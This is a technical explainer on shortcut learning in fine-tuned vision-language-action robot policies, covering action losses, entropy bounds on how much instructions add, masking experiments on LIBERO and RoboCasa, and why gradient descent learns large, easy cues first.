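# Shortcut learning in fine-tuning: why gradient descent on an action loss can bypass higher-level representations

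## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning takes a shortcut?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data, instead of the property its designers wanted it to use. Such a model does well on more data of the same kind but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, but the same thing can happen to a robot policy, the program that turns a robot's camera images into movements. Many policies now start out as networks that can already recognise objects and interpret sentences, yet after training on robot data, some of them ignore the instructions they receive. A common explanation is that training lowers an error measured on recorded actions, and a policy can sometimes lower that error without using the instruction.

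### The parts of a vision-language-action model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a network pretrained on images and text that can describe, locate and reason about what it sees. Engineers turn one into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t),\qquad o_t=[I_t,\ \ell_t,\ q_t],\qquad A_t=[a_t,\ a_{t+1},\ \dots,\ a_{t+H-1}].$$

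The observation $o_t$ contains the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's state $q_t$, usually its joint positions. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, meaning the next $H$ actions. Most VLAs receive only the current observation.

π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, is a typical specimen. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took an open VLM with 3 billion parameters as the backbone, the pretrained part. To it they attached an action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters that produces the actions and that started from random weights. The expert has access to the backbone's internal features at every layer. Some of those features encode objects, their identity and the meaning of the instruction, and these make up the higher-level representation. Others carry plainer information, such as where the camera stands. The joint angles,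 meanwhile, enter on the expert's own side of the network, so they can influence the action without passing through the backbone's weights. All of this can reach the action, and none of it has to.

Some VLAs have no separate expert. In OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the backbone itself outputs the actions, much as it would output words.

### What the training error measures

The usual way to train or adapt a VLA is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times while the robot logs its camera images, joint positions and actions. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the action loss, which is the difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The robot never attempts the task during training, and the datasets can be small. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action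 Models*, adapted OpenVLA, which had already learned from a million robot episodes, using datasets that each contained 500 demonstrations across ten tasks.

Three action losses are common. OpenVLA's original one is cross-entropy on action tokens. An action there consists of seven numbers, three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The model cuts the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts the bins one after another. If $b_d$ is the bin that holds the recorded value of number $d$, the loss for one action is

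$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_{d=1}^{7}\log p_\theta(b_d\mid o_t,\ b_1,\dots,b_{d-1}).$$

Only the probability on the recorded bin counts.

L1 regression drops the bins. The network outputs the numbers directly, and the loss is the average absolute gap between each predicted number $\hat a_{k,d}$ and the recorded one, over a chunk of $K$ actions with $D$ numbers each:

$$L_{1}=\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\hat a_{k,d}-a_{k,d}\right|.$$

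Kim and colleagues used this loss with chunks of eight actions in simulation. These changes and faster decoding raised OpenVLA's average success rate on a standard benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%.

π0 uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods that generate images. Training takes the recorded chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so that $A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$. The network sees the mixture and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk:

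$$L_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\left\|v_\theta(A^{\tau},o_t,\tau)-(A-\epsilon)\right\|^{2}.$$

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along its own predictions. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, $\epsilon-A$. Their rule for taking the steps only works with $A-\epsilon$, which is also the form in *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026), the description of a more recent compact policy.)

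The mathematics differs, but all three compare the policy's output only with the recorded action. The instruction $\ell_t$ appears only as an input. No term measures whether an internal feature picks out the object that the instruction names, or whether the spoon ended up on the towel. Two policies with identical outputs on every training example therefore have identical losses, even if one uses the instruction and the other uses the position of the camera.

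Each loss also covers only a single action or a short chunk of actions. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. At that rate, a chunk lasts one second, while some of the tasks Black and colleagues trained it on take tens of minutes. A one-centimetre error at the moment of grasping may ruin such a task, yet L1 regression gives it the same loss as a one-centimetre error in empty air.

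Kadam and Parsa point out, however, that several VLAs train on robot actions and web data at once, answering questions about images alongside the robot task. This adds a separate loss on separate examples but leaves the action loss unchanged. A laboratory that fine-tunes only on its own demonstrations has just the action loss.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. In the early 1900s, a German horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse got 89% of the answers right when he could still see the questioner, but only two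 out of 35 when he could not.

The cue turned out to be a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the tapping reached the number they expected. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue at the wrong number. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. They are stronger evidence than the results with blinders, because they show what Hans was following as well as what he could not do.

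Machine learning has a close counterpart, and by coincidence it also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a source tag in a corner, and the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A deep neural network fine-tuned on the same pictures based its answer on the horse and rider instead, and cutting out the tag left its decision almost unchanged. (It had a different weakness: it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the edge of the image.)

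*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups cases like these under the name "shortcut learning". Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images correctly using at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location. It learned to use location, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere.

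A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training data through a cue that stops working when conditions change. The intended rule is the one the designers want. In the star and moon example, that rule is to go by shape, and for a robot it is something like finding the object that the instruction names and reaching for it. Which rule counts as intended is a human judgement. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have learned from the star and moon images which rule its makers had in mind.

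The definition depends on two kinds of test. An in-distribution test uses conditions that match the training data, as when researchers set aside a random share of the same recordings. A model passes this test whether it has learned the shortcut or the intended rule. An out-of-distribution test changes the conditions, and only this kind of test can reveal a shortcut. These failures keep surprising people partly because researchers have long reported in-distribution scores. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, still lists cases in computer vision, medical imaging and large language models.

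Robotics has tests of both kinds, and a few benchmarks and one training dataset recur in the experiments. LIBERO, the most widely reported VLA benchmark, tests a simulated arm on suites of tasks that vary in layout, objects, goal or length. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters LIBERO's test scenes systematically and concludes that scores above 90% on the original mostly reflect memorised mappings. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot set-ups and was built so that its results track those on the physical machines. The training dataset, Open X-Embodiment, pools more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions.

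### Two tasks, two viewpoints

Suppose a robot has to learn two tasks, C and D, from recordings, each paired with the instruction for its task. The camera is always at viewpoint A in recordings of C and at viewpoint B in recordings of D. Two rules fit this data perfectly. The intended rule is to perform the task given in the instruction. The viewpoint rule is to perform C when the camera is at A and D when it is at B.

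| | Instruction asks for C | Instruction asks for D |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint A | In the training data. Both rules lead to C. | Not in the training data. The intended rule leads to D, the viewpoint rule to C. |
| Viewpoint B | Not in the training data. The intended rule leads to C, the viewpoint rule to D. | In the training data. Both rules lead to D. |

A test on either of the missing combinations is a crossed test, which pairs the cue of one training task with the instruction of another to see which the policy follows. Pfungst's 14 taps came from the same kind of test. Failure in a crossed test proves little, since the policy may just handle unfamiliar combinations badly. Competent performance of the wrong task is much better evidence of a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on such a pair of tasks, and from viewpoint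 A with the instruction for D, the arm carried out C.

Viewpoint is the cleanest example of a cue, but the background, the set of objects on the table or the starting pose of the arm could also be cues. Kim and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their two-armed robot, which had cameras on its wrists as well as overhead. They found that its policies could rely on accidental visual patterns and follow instructions poorly, so they added a component that mixes the instruction into the visual features.

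### Three claims in one

The statement that fine-tuning takes a shortcut combines three claims. Each needs different evidence, and any of them could be false in a particular case.

One claim is that there is an easy way to reach low loss. This depends on the data and the loss, so researchers can check it before training by measuring how well the viewpoint, or some other cue, predicts the recorded actions. The example with C and D was constructed to have such a shortcut. The shortcut would disappear if the camera filmed both tasks from both places, because the viewpoint would then carry no information about which task to perform.

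Saying that fine-tuning takes a shortcut also means claiming that gradient descent finds the easy route first. A shortcut can exist without training taking it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network was trained on the same tagged pictures as the other classifier but did not depend on the tags. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location to separate stars from moons, because its design makes it largely indifferent to where in an image a pattern appears. The claim therefore needs support from how networks learn, and the usual candidate is simplicity bias, their tendency to rely on simple features even when complex ones predict as well. What counts as easy depends on the network and its starting weights. The instruction might be easy to use for a backbone that already links words to objects, but not for an action expert with random weights. Crossed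 tests on copies of the policy saved at intervals during training would show which rule appears first.

The strongest claim is that learning the shortcut leaves little training signal for anything else. Gradient descent changes the weights in response to error, so if the viewpoint already accounts for the recorded actions, little error remains to push the network towards using the instruction. Geirhos and colleagues describe this effect in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, where learning tends to stall once the network has a simple predictor. They also mention a parallel in animals, the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too. But a policy could also learn to use the viewpoint early in training and the instruction later. In that case, more training on the same recordings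 would fix the problem, whereas it would not if the training signal had run out.

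## When do demonstrations let a policy ignore the instruction?

A policy can ignore its instruction with little increase in action loss when the camera image already identifies the task. If every recording that shows a closed drawer is of someone opening it, the words "open the drawer" don't help a network predict the actions once it has the image. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea as an inequality that limits how far the instruction can lower the action loss.

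### A ceiling on what the instruction can add

The inequality relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an image $v$ leaves several instructions $\ell$ possible, with probabilities $p(\ell\mid v)$. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction, averaged over all the images in the data, is

$$H(\ell\mid v)=-\mathbb{E}_{v}\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid v)\log_2 p(\ell\mid v).$$

The unit is the bit. Take a dataset with two equally common tasks. If the scene has no bearing on which task the operator is performing, $H(\ell\mid v)$ is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the scene points to the right task 98% of the time, it is

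$$-0.98\log_2 0.98-0.02\log_2 0.02\approx 0.03+0.11=0.14\ \text{bits}.$$

If the scene always identifies the task, the entropy is zero.

What matters for training is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the recorded action $a$ once the policy has the image. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, $I(a;\ell\mid v)$. It is symmetric: the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action by exactly as much as the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction. There are therefore two ways to write it:

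$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen both the image and the action. It cannot be negative, so

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

The step from here to the loss is short. With cross-entropy on action tokens, the lowest average loss that any policy can reach is the entropy of the recorded action given the policy's inputs. That is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ for a policy with both inputs and $H(a\mid v)$ for one that has only the image. The gap between them is the mutual information, which gives

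$$L_{\text{both}}\ \le\ L_{\text{image only}}\ \le\ L_{\text{both}}+H(\ell\mid v).$$

In the 98% case, the best vision-only policy is at most 0.14 bits per action worse than the best policy overall. By comparison, guessing OpenVLA's seven action bins at random gives a loss of 56 bits (7 × 8). Training can therefore remove almost all of the avoidable part of that loss without using the instruction.

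The instruction's actual benefit can be well below the ceiling. If operators describe one task in ten different ways, nobody can predict the wording from the image, and $H(\ell\mid v)$ goes up. But the arm moves the same way whatever the wording, so the mutual information does not change. Paraphrasing the instructions in a dataset may help a policy handle new phrasing, but it does not add any training signal for using the instruction to choose a task.

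A policy that ignores the instruction can also fail often when the entropy is small, because the entropy is an average over frames. For example, two tasks might begin from the same arrangement of objects, with 200 frames in each recording. For the first 20 frames, the image fits both tasks equally well. After that, the image shows which object the arm is heading for, and so which task it is doing. The entropy is 1 bit for a tenth of the frames and zero for the rest, which averages 0.1 bits, less than in the 98% case. Yet the policy will set off on the wrong task about half the time.

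### Why robot recordings give the task away

One reason a policy can ignore the instruction is the way people collect demonstrations. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how an operator typically performs one task repeatedly in a fixed scene. A cabinet in view then nearly always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", and a bottle with "pick up the bottle", so the policy can usually infer the task from the scene alone.

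Xu and colleagues put more weight on an imbalance between frames and instructions. A 20-second demonstration at 50 frames a second provides 1,000 pairs of image and action, all with the same sentence. A dataset therefore has far fewer independent pairings of scene and instruction than frames. With only 500 such pairings in 500 demonstrations, a chance difference in lighting or layout may well distinguish the tasks. The imbalance alone does not make the sentence predictable, however. If operators performed ten different tasks at one unchanged table, each recording would still have 1,000 frames and one sentence, but its opening frames would give no hint of the task.

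*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audits the instructions in these datasets. RT-1, a large set of kitchen recordings, has 577 different instructions in more than 3.7 million entries, with a total vocabulary of 49 words. LIBERO has 112 different instructions in 6,500 entries. In every VLA dataset the paper examines, fewer than 2% of the entries are distinct.

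That percentage probably overstates the repetition in some datasets, because it seems to count time steps rather than episodes. Bridge, a collection of recordings from a low-cost robot arm, has 11,693 different instructions in 864,000 entries, or 1.4%. But Lian and colleagues list only 25,460 episodes for Bridge, so the figure would be about 46% as a share of episodes. For RT-1, the share of episodes would still be below 1%.

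The way RT-1 pairs verbs with objects is a more direct sign of trouble. Operators often pick up the banana but never move it, and "knock" occurs mostly with can-shaped objects, although a sponge can be knocked over too. In such data, recognising the object narrows down the task. However, Wanna and colleagues examined only the text, so their audit does not show how well the images predict the instruction.

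Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested the effect of instructions by changing them while keeping the recordings the same. They reasoned that because the instruction stays the same while a robot approaches, grasps and carries an object, a model may learn to treat it as little more than a label for the task. They split 43,771 episodes from BridgeData V2, a larger version of Bridge, into segments and had a language model describe the robot's movement in each one. Then they trained five kinds of VLA on the original instructions plus these descriptions, and trained control models on the original instructions alone.

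To test whether the arm followed corrections, Park and colleagues reran failed episodes in simulation, once with a correction such as "move the gripper left" and once with its opposite. They then checked whether the two paths differed in the direction the words called for. They did in about 84% of episodes with the new descriptions and about 53% with the controls, where chance is 50%.

The result fits the inequality. A description such as "move left" can specify part of the action that the image leaves undetermined, while an instruction that stays the same throughout the episode can do this less often. But the improvement was narrow. The retrained models still did no better than chance when asked to grip a carrot by a particular end, and their training descriptions had rarely mentioned parts of objects. Park and colleagues also changed the timing and content of the instructions together,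 so we cannot tell from the experiment which of the two mattered.

### Training a policy without instructions

Xu and colleagues assume that $H(\ell\mid v)$ is small in robot data, but do not measure it. Lian and colleagues investigated the question on three datasets by training a VLA with the instruction hidden and comparing it with a normal copy. Their model combined a 4-billion-parameter VLM backbone with an action expert.

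| Test | Success with instruction | Success without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

Lian and colleagues used the humanoid tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Hiding the instruction lowered the success rate by about three percentage points, which could be chance with 50 trials on each of 24 tasks. If the two copies of the policy were equally dexterous, the one without instructions must have attempted the right task more than 90% of the time.

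Individual tasks differed from the average. When the robot had to move an object from a plate to a bowl, success fell from 60% to 26% without the instruction. On the six tasks that involved putting something away and closing a door or drawer, the vision-only copy succeeded slightly more often than the normal one (54.0% against 50.3%). So even within one benchmark, the image alone seems to be enough to identify some tasks but not others.

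LIBERO provides the cleanest comparison. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the vision-only policy's success rate fell little or not at all. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so the same bowl might have to go in the drawer or on the stove. Success there fell to 9.8%, about what a policy would achieve by choosing one of the ten tasks at random and performing it well.

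The 97.4% matters as much as the 9.8% because it shows that behaviour cloning can teach a policy to follow instructions, at least for tasks and scenes in the training data. The normal copy had the same architecture and the same kind of action loss, and its developers added nothing to make it attend to language. It still learned to use the instruction in the suite where the recordings required it.

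In their third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal (the RT-1 dataset), which cover more varied scenes. The action loss reached 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. They call these losses comparable and conclude that visual shortcuts exist even in diverse data. But 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08, so the instruction evidently supplied information that the network was not getting from the images. This experiment gives the weakest support of the three to the idea that the scene determines the instruction.

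Lian and colleagues rely more on the later test in SimplerEnv, which looks different from the training scenes. There, the vision-only policy almost never succeeded, while the normal copy averaged 55.2%. They infer that the vision-only policy had fitted the recordings using cues such as lighting or background, which failed in the simulator. They may be right, but they don't report the same policy's success rate in familiar scenes, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the new images and how much from the missing instruction.

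In *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a policy propose several actions and chose between them by comparing its normal predictions with those it made when part of the input was hidden. On SimplerEnv's pick-and-place tasks, hiding the robot's state worked best, which they attribute to the model having already memorised how to pick and place objects without instructions. Hiding the text worked best on RoboCasa because, they suggest, the model could not work out the right action without it.

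This reverses the pattern that Lian and colleagues found, since SimplerEnv is now the benchmark where a policy can succeed without language. The reversal is probably due partly to the two groups using different RoboCasa tasks. Jang and colleagues used several types of task, while Lian and colleagues used only variations on picking something up and putting it somewhere. The evidence from Jang and colleagues is also indirect. On RoboCasa, hiding the text led to 48.1% success and hiding the state to 46.7%, which is a small difference to base an explanation on.

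Lian and colleagues also tried to estimate the entropy itself by having the fine-tuned backbone predict the instruction from the image on LIBERO Goal. The normal model's average error was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but with ten equally likely tasks, the entropy of the whole instruction cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. The high error more likely reflects damage to the backbone's ability to predict text, since the same model produced gibberish when given a maths problem. A separate classifier trained to guess the task from the image would give a better estimate, and its average error on recordings it had not seen would be an upper limit on the entropy.

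### The bound and the losses in use

The inequality concerns log-likelihood, so it applies directly to models such as OpenVLA that predict action tokens with cross-entropy. Most newer models, including the one in *LangForce*, use flow matching, where the loss is a squared distance. A gap in that loss is not measured in bits, so comparing it with $H(\ell\mid v)$ requires further assumptions.

The same reasoning applies more loosely when the policy trains with L1 regression. Suppose two tasks call for actions a distance $D$ apart. A vision-only policy does best by predicting the action for the likelier task. In the 98% case, it is wrong by $D$ in 2% of frames, so its extra loss is $0.02D$. If the scene gives no hint about the task, the extra loss is $0.5D$. The extra loss from ignoring the instruction therefore depends on how far apart the actions are as well as on how predictable the task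 is. Confusing two tasks that involve almost the same movement adds little loss, even if the policy puts the cup on the wrong shelf as a result.

In flow matching, the network also sees the recorded action chunk mixed with noise, and the loss averages over different noise levels. The instruction can help determine where the arm should go when the mixture is mostly noise, but it adds almost nothing when the mixture is mostly the recorded chunk, which already shows where the arm went.

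If the image determines the instruction exactly, a sufficiently flexible vision-only policy can match, on every frame, the output of any policy that also uses the instruction. Ignoring the instruction then adds no loss, whichever loss function is used.

### Whether training takes the shortcut

Xu and colleagues show that a vision-only policy can come close to the lowest possible loss, but this does not imply their conclusion that training will produce such a policy. The inequality compares the best vision-only policy with the best policy that also receives the instruction, and it does not describe gradient descent. If the instruction adds any information, the policy with the lowest loss uses it, and a perfect optimiser would find that policy.

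Lian and colleagues go further and write that the vanishing mutual information prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. But in the example with tasks C and D, the camera position always matches the instruction, so each makes the other redundant. A network could choose the task from the words, ignore the camera position, and fit the demonstrations equally well. The inequality doesn't predict which of the two the network will use. Some other factor must determine that, and the usual candidate is simplicity bias, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assert without proof in *APT*.

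The three masking experiments also leave this open. In each, the vision-only policy could use only the image. Its score of 99.6% on LIBERO Object shows that a shortcut was available there, but not that the normal copy, which scored 98.8%, used it. Determining whether it did would require a crossed test.

Models seem to differ in whether they ignore the instruction. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares models on LIBERO-Plus, a variant of LIBERO that attaches extra parameters to most instructions. Removing this text raised the success of two SmolVLA models by up to 51.7 percentage points, while eight other models changed by at most 8.2 points. Adding two ordinary words to LIBERO's standard instructions also made the SmolVLA models worse, although both would perform a different task when given that task's instruction. Their sensitivity to stray words suggests poor language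 understanding, but these two models clearly depended on the text, even on a benchmark where most scenes give away the task. The results for the other eight are harder to interpret, because extra words might not affect a model that ignores the instruction or one that understands it.

How much of the failure is due to the optimiser depends on whether the entropy is small or exactly zero. In the example with C and D it is zero, so the viewpoint rule fits the recordings as well as the other rule does. Gradient descent may still favour one of them, but even a better optimiser could not find evidence in the recordings for choosing between them. Fixing the problem therefore requires something beyond the existing loss and recordings. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes that could serve several tasks, and their own method adds a training term that rewards actions from which the instruction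 can be recovered.

In the 98% case, some demonstrations do distinguish following the instruction from following the viewpoint rule. Among 500 demonstrations, about ten would show the less likely task for their scene, and the viewpoint rule gets those ten wrong. A network can reduce the remaining error by learning to use the instruction, but it can also memorise the ten recordings from some incidental detail, such as a shadow on the table, and go on ignoring the instruction everywhere else.

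## Why does gradient descent learn the easy feature first?

Gradient descent learns some patterns in a dataset much faster than others. The speed depends on how well a pattern predicts the target and how large it is in the input. A large cue that is usually right can therefore remove most of the error before a small cue that is always right has had much effect. This is easiest to see in linear networks, where the course of training has an exact solution.

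### Learning speed in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the learning dynamics of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its training still has the long plateaus and sudden improvements seen in larger networks.

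The solution splits the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. Let $a$ be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and $b$ the weight from there to the output pattern. Gradient descent on the squared error changes them at the rates

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

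where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. What matters for the output is the product $u=ab$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, it follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

The product creeps up from its small starting value, rises steeply and then levels off at $s$. Integrating the equation gives the time it takes to get from $u_0$ to $u_f$:

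$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\left[\ln\frac{u_f}{s-u_f}-\ln\frac{u_0}{s-u_0}\right].$$

The logarithms change slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Suppose two modes have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. By the time the network has learned 99% of the stronger mode, it has learned only 6% of the weaker one.

This solution assumes that the modes do not interfere with one another and that $a$ equals $b$, which is a reasonable approximation when training starts from small random weights. It also assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was still a good approximation for linear networks with small random weights and for one nonlinear network, though they warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

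Yunis's (2026) thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for the same behaviour in practical networks by tracking the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies each direction of its input. Across image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, the largest singular values grew disproportionately fast. Deleting the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last barely changed the loss. The layers did not start out aligned with one another, although the theory assumes they do, and the alignment that developed was weak and mostly faded. The unequal growth therefore seems to occur even when the proof's assumptions don't hold. These experiments don't show whether the fast-growing directions encode shortcuts or the features that designers want.

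### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

Some cues are much larger than others in the raw input. Whitening removes this difference, which matters a great deal for shortcuts. Its effect appears even in a model with a single layer of weights.

Let the target $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The model receives two inputs. The first is the intended cue, $y$ itself, which is always right. The second is the shortcut, $3z$, where $z$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $y$ in 95% of cases, so the shortcut is three times as large but less reliable. The model's output is $w_1\cdot 3z+w_2\cdot y$, both weights start at zero, and training minimises half the mean squared error. The best weights are $w^*=(0,1)$, which ignore the shortcut.

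With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\mathbb{E}\big[x\,(y-w\cdot x)\big]=\Sigma\,(w^*-w),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}9&2.7\\2.7&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average products of the inputs. Its off-diagonal entry is $3\times(0.95-0.05)=2.7$. The learning rates are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, which solve $\lambda^2-10\lambda+1.71=0$:

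$$\lambda=5\pm\sqrt{23.29},\qquad \lambda_1\approx 9.83,\quad \lambda_2\approx 0.174.$$

Along each eigenvector, the distance to the best weights shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The fast direction is $(0.956,\ 0.293)$, which is mostly the shortcut. The slow direction is $(-0.293,\ 0.956)$, mostly the intended cue, and the model learns it 56 times more slowly. The mean squared error starts at 1 and has a part for each direction:

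$$\text{error}(t)\approx 0.84\,e^{-2\lambda_1 t}+0.16\,e^{-2\lambda_2 t}.$$

Learning the fast direction therefore removes about 84% of the error. If the model had learned that direction completely and the slow one not at all, its weights would be about $(0.280,\ 0.086)$. For a case with $y=+1$, the intended cue then contributes 0.086 to the output, and the shortcut contributes 0.839 if it agrees with that cue or $-0.839$ if it conflicts. The output is 0.92 when the cues agree but $-0.75$ when they conflict, so the model gets the conflicting case wrong.

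The slow direction gradually corrects this. Once the fast direction has settled, the output in a conflicting case with $y=+1$ is

$$1-1.754\,e^{-0.174\,t},$$

which reaches zero at $t=\ln 1.754/0.174\approx 3.2$. The characteristic time of the fast direction is $1/9.83\approx 0.10$, so the correct rule takes over about 32 times later. With a step size of 0.01, that means 10 steps for the fast direction and about 320 for the switch.

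| Training time | Mean squared error | Output when the cues agree ($y=+1$) | Output when they conflict ($y=+1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The error has already fallen by 95% when the switch comes. If an engineer stopped training at time 1 because the error curve looked flat, the model would be right in 95% of cases and wrong whenever the cues conflict.

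The size of the cues determines the outcome. If the inputs were $z$ and $3y$ instead, the learning rates would not change, but the fast direction would consist mostly of the intended cue, and the model would handle conflicting cases correctly from the first step. Whitening the inputs would also remove the problem, because the weights would move straight towards the best solution. Optimisers that rescale their steps can also change how fast the model learns along each direction.

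The shortcut's 5% error rate matters just as much. If $z$ always equalled $y$, the slow learning rate would be zero. The weights would stop at $(0.3,\ 0.1)$ with no error, and the model would follow the shortcut in every conflicting case, however long it trained. This corresponds to tasks C and D, where the viewpoint always matched the instruction.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect this kind of calculation to shortcuts in nonlinear networks. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel stays nearly constant during training. The part of the error that lies along its eigenvector $v_i$ then decays as

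$$\langle v_i,\ Y-f\rangle=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\ Y\rangle,$$

where $Y$ holds the targets, $f$ the outputs and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a linear model the kernel is just the dot product of two inputs, which leads back to the example above.

Lim and colleagues then examined which parts of an image the top eigenfunctions depended on. The eigenfunctions depended on the patch for a small convolutional network trained on digits with a corner patch that indicated the label, and on the background for photographs of water birds and land birds. The researchers also inspected a pretrained image network's test predictions and picked out by hand a "shortcut label" that it seemed to have learned in place of the true one. These shortcut labels aligned more closely with the large eigenvalues than the true labels did, but this comparison is less convincing because the researchers based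 their choice of labels on the network's own predictions.

### Simplicity bias in nonlinear networks

In the linear example, gradient descent eventually learns the correct rule. Experiments suggest that nonlinear networks may not learn it within a normal training run, or at all.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. A network could sort the 50,000 training images using either half. The four standard image classifiers they trained all relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not change the classifiers' predictions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy from the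 photographs alone.

The synthetic experiments defined simplicity more precisely, calling a feature simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. A linear feature needs one cut-off, with one class above it and the other below. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands need four cut-offs. When the data contained one linear feature and 249 five-band features, each perfectly predictive, the networks used only the linear one. They were able to learn the slabs, since networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy.

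Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer that receives one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise inputs. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies nearly every new example correctly. By then its weights on the linear feature are large, while its weights on the three-band feature have barely moved from their random starting values.

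In a further experiment, the linear feature was only 95% predictive, while the seven-band features remained perfect. The networks still depended on the linear feature, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%, even after an extensive search over training settings. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which the linear feature alone cannot explain, so they presumably memorised many of the cases it got wrong. The two-weight linear model could not memorise such exceptions, but a robot policy in the 98% case can.

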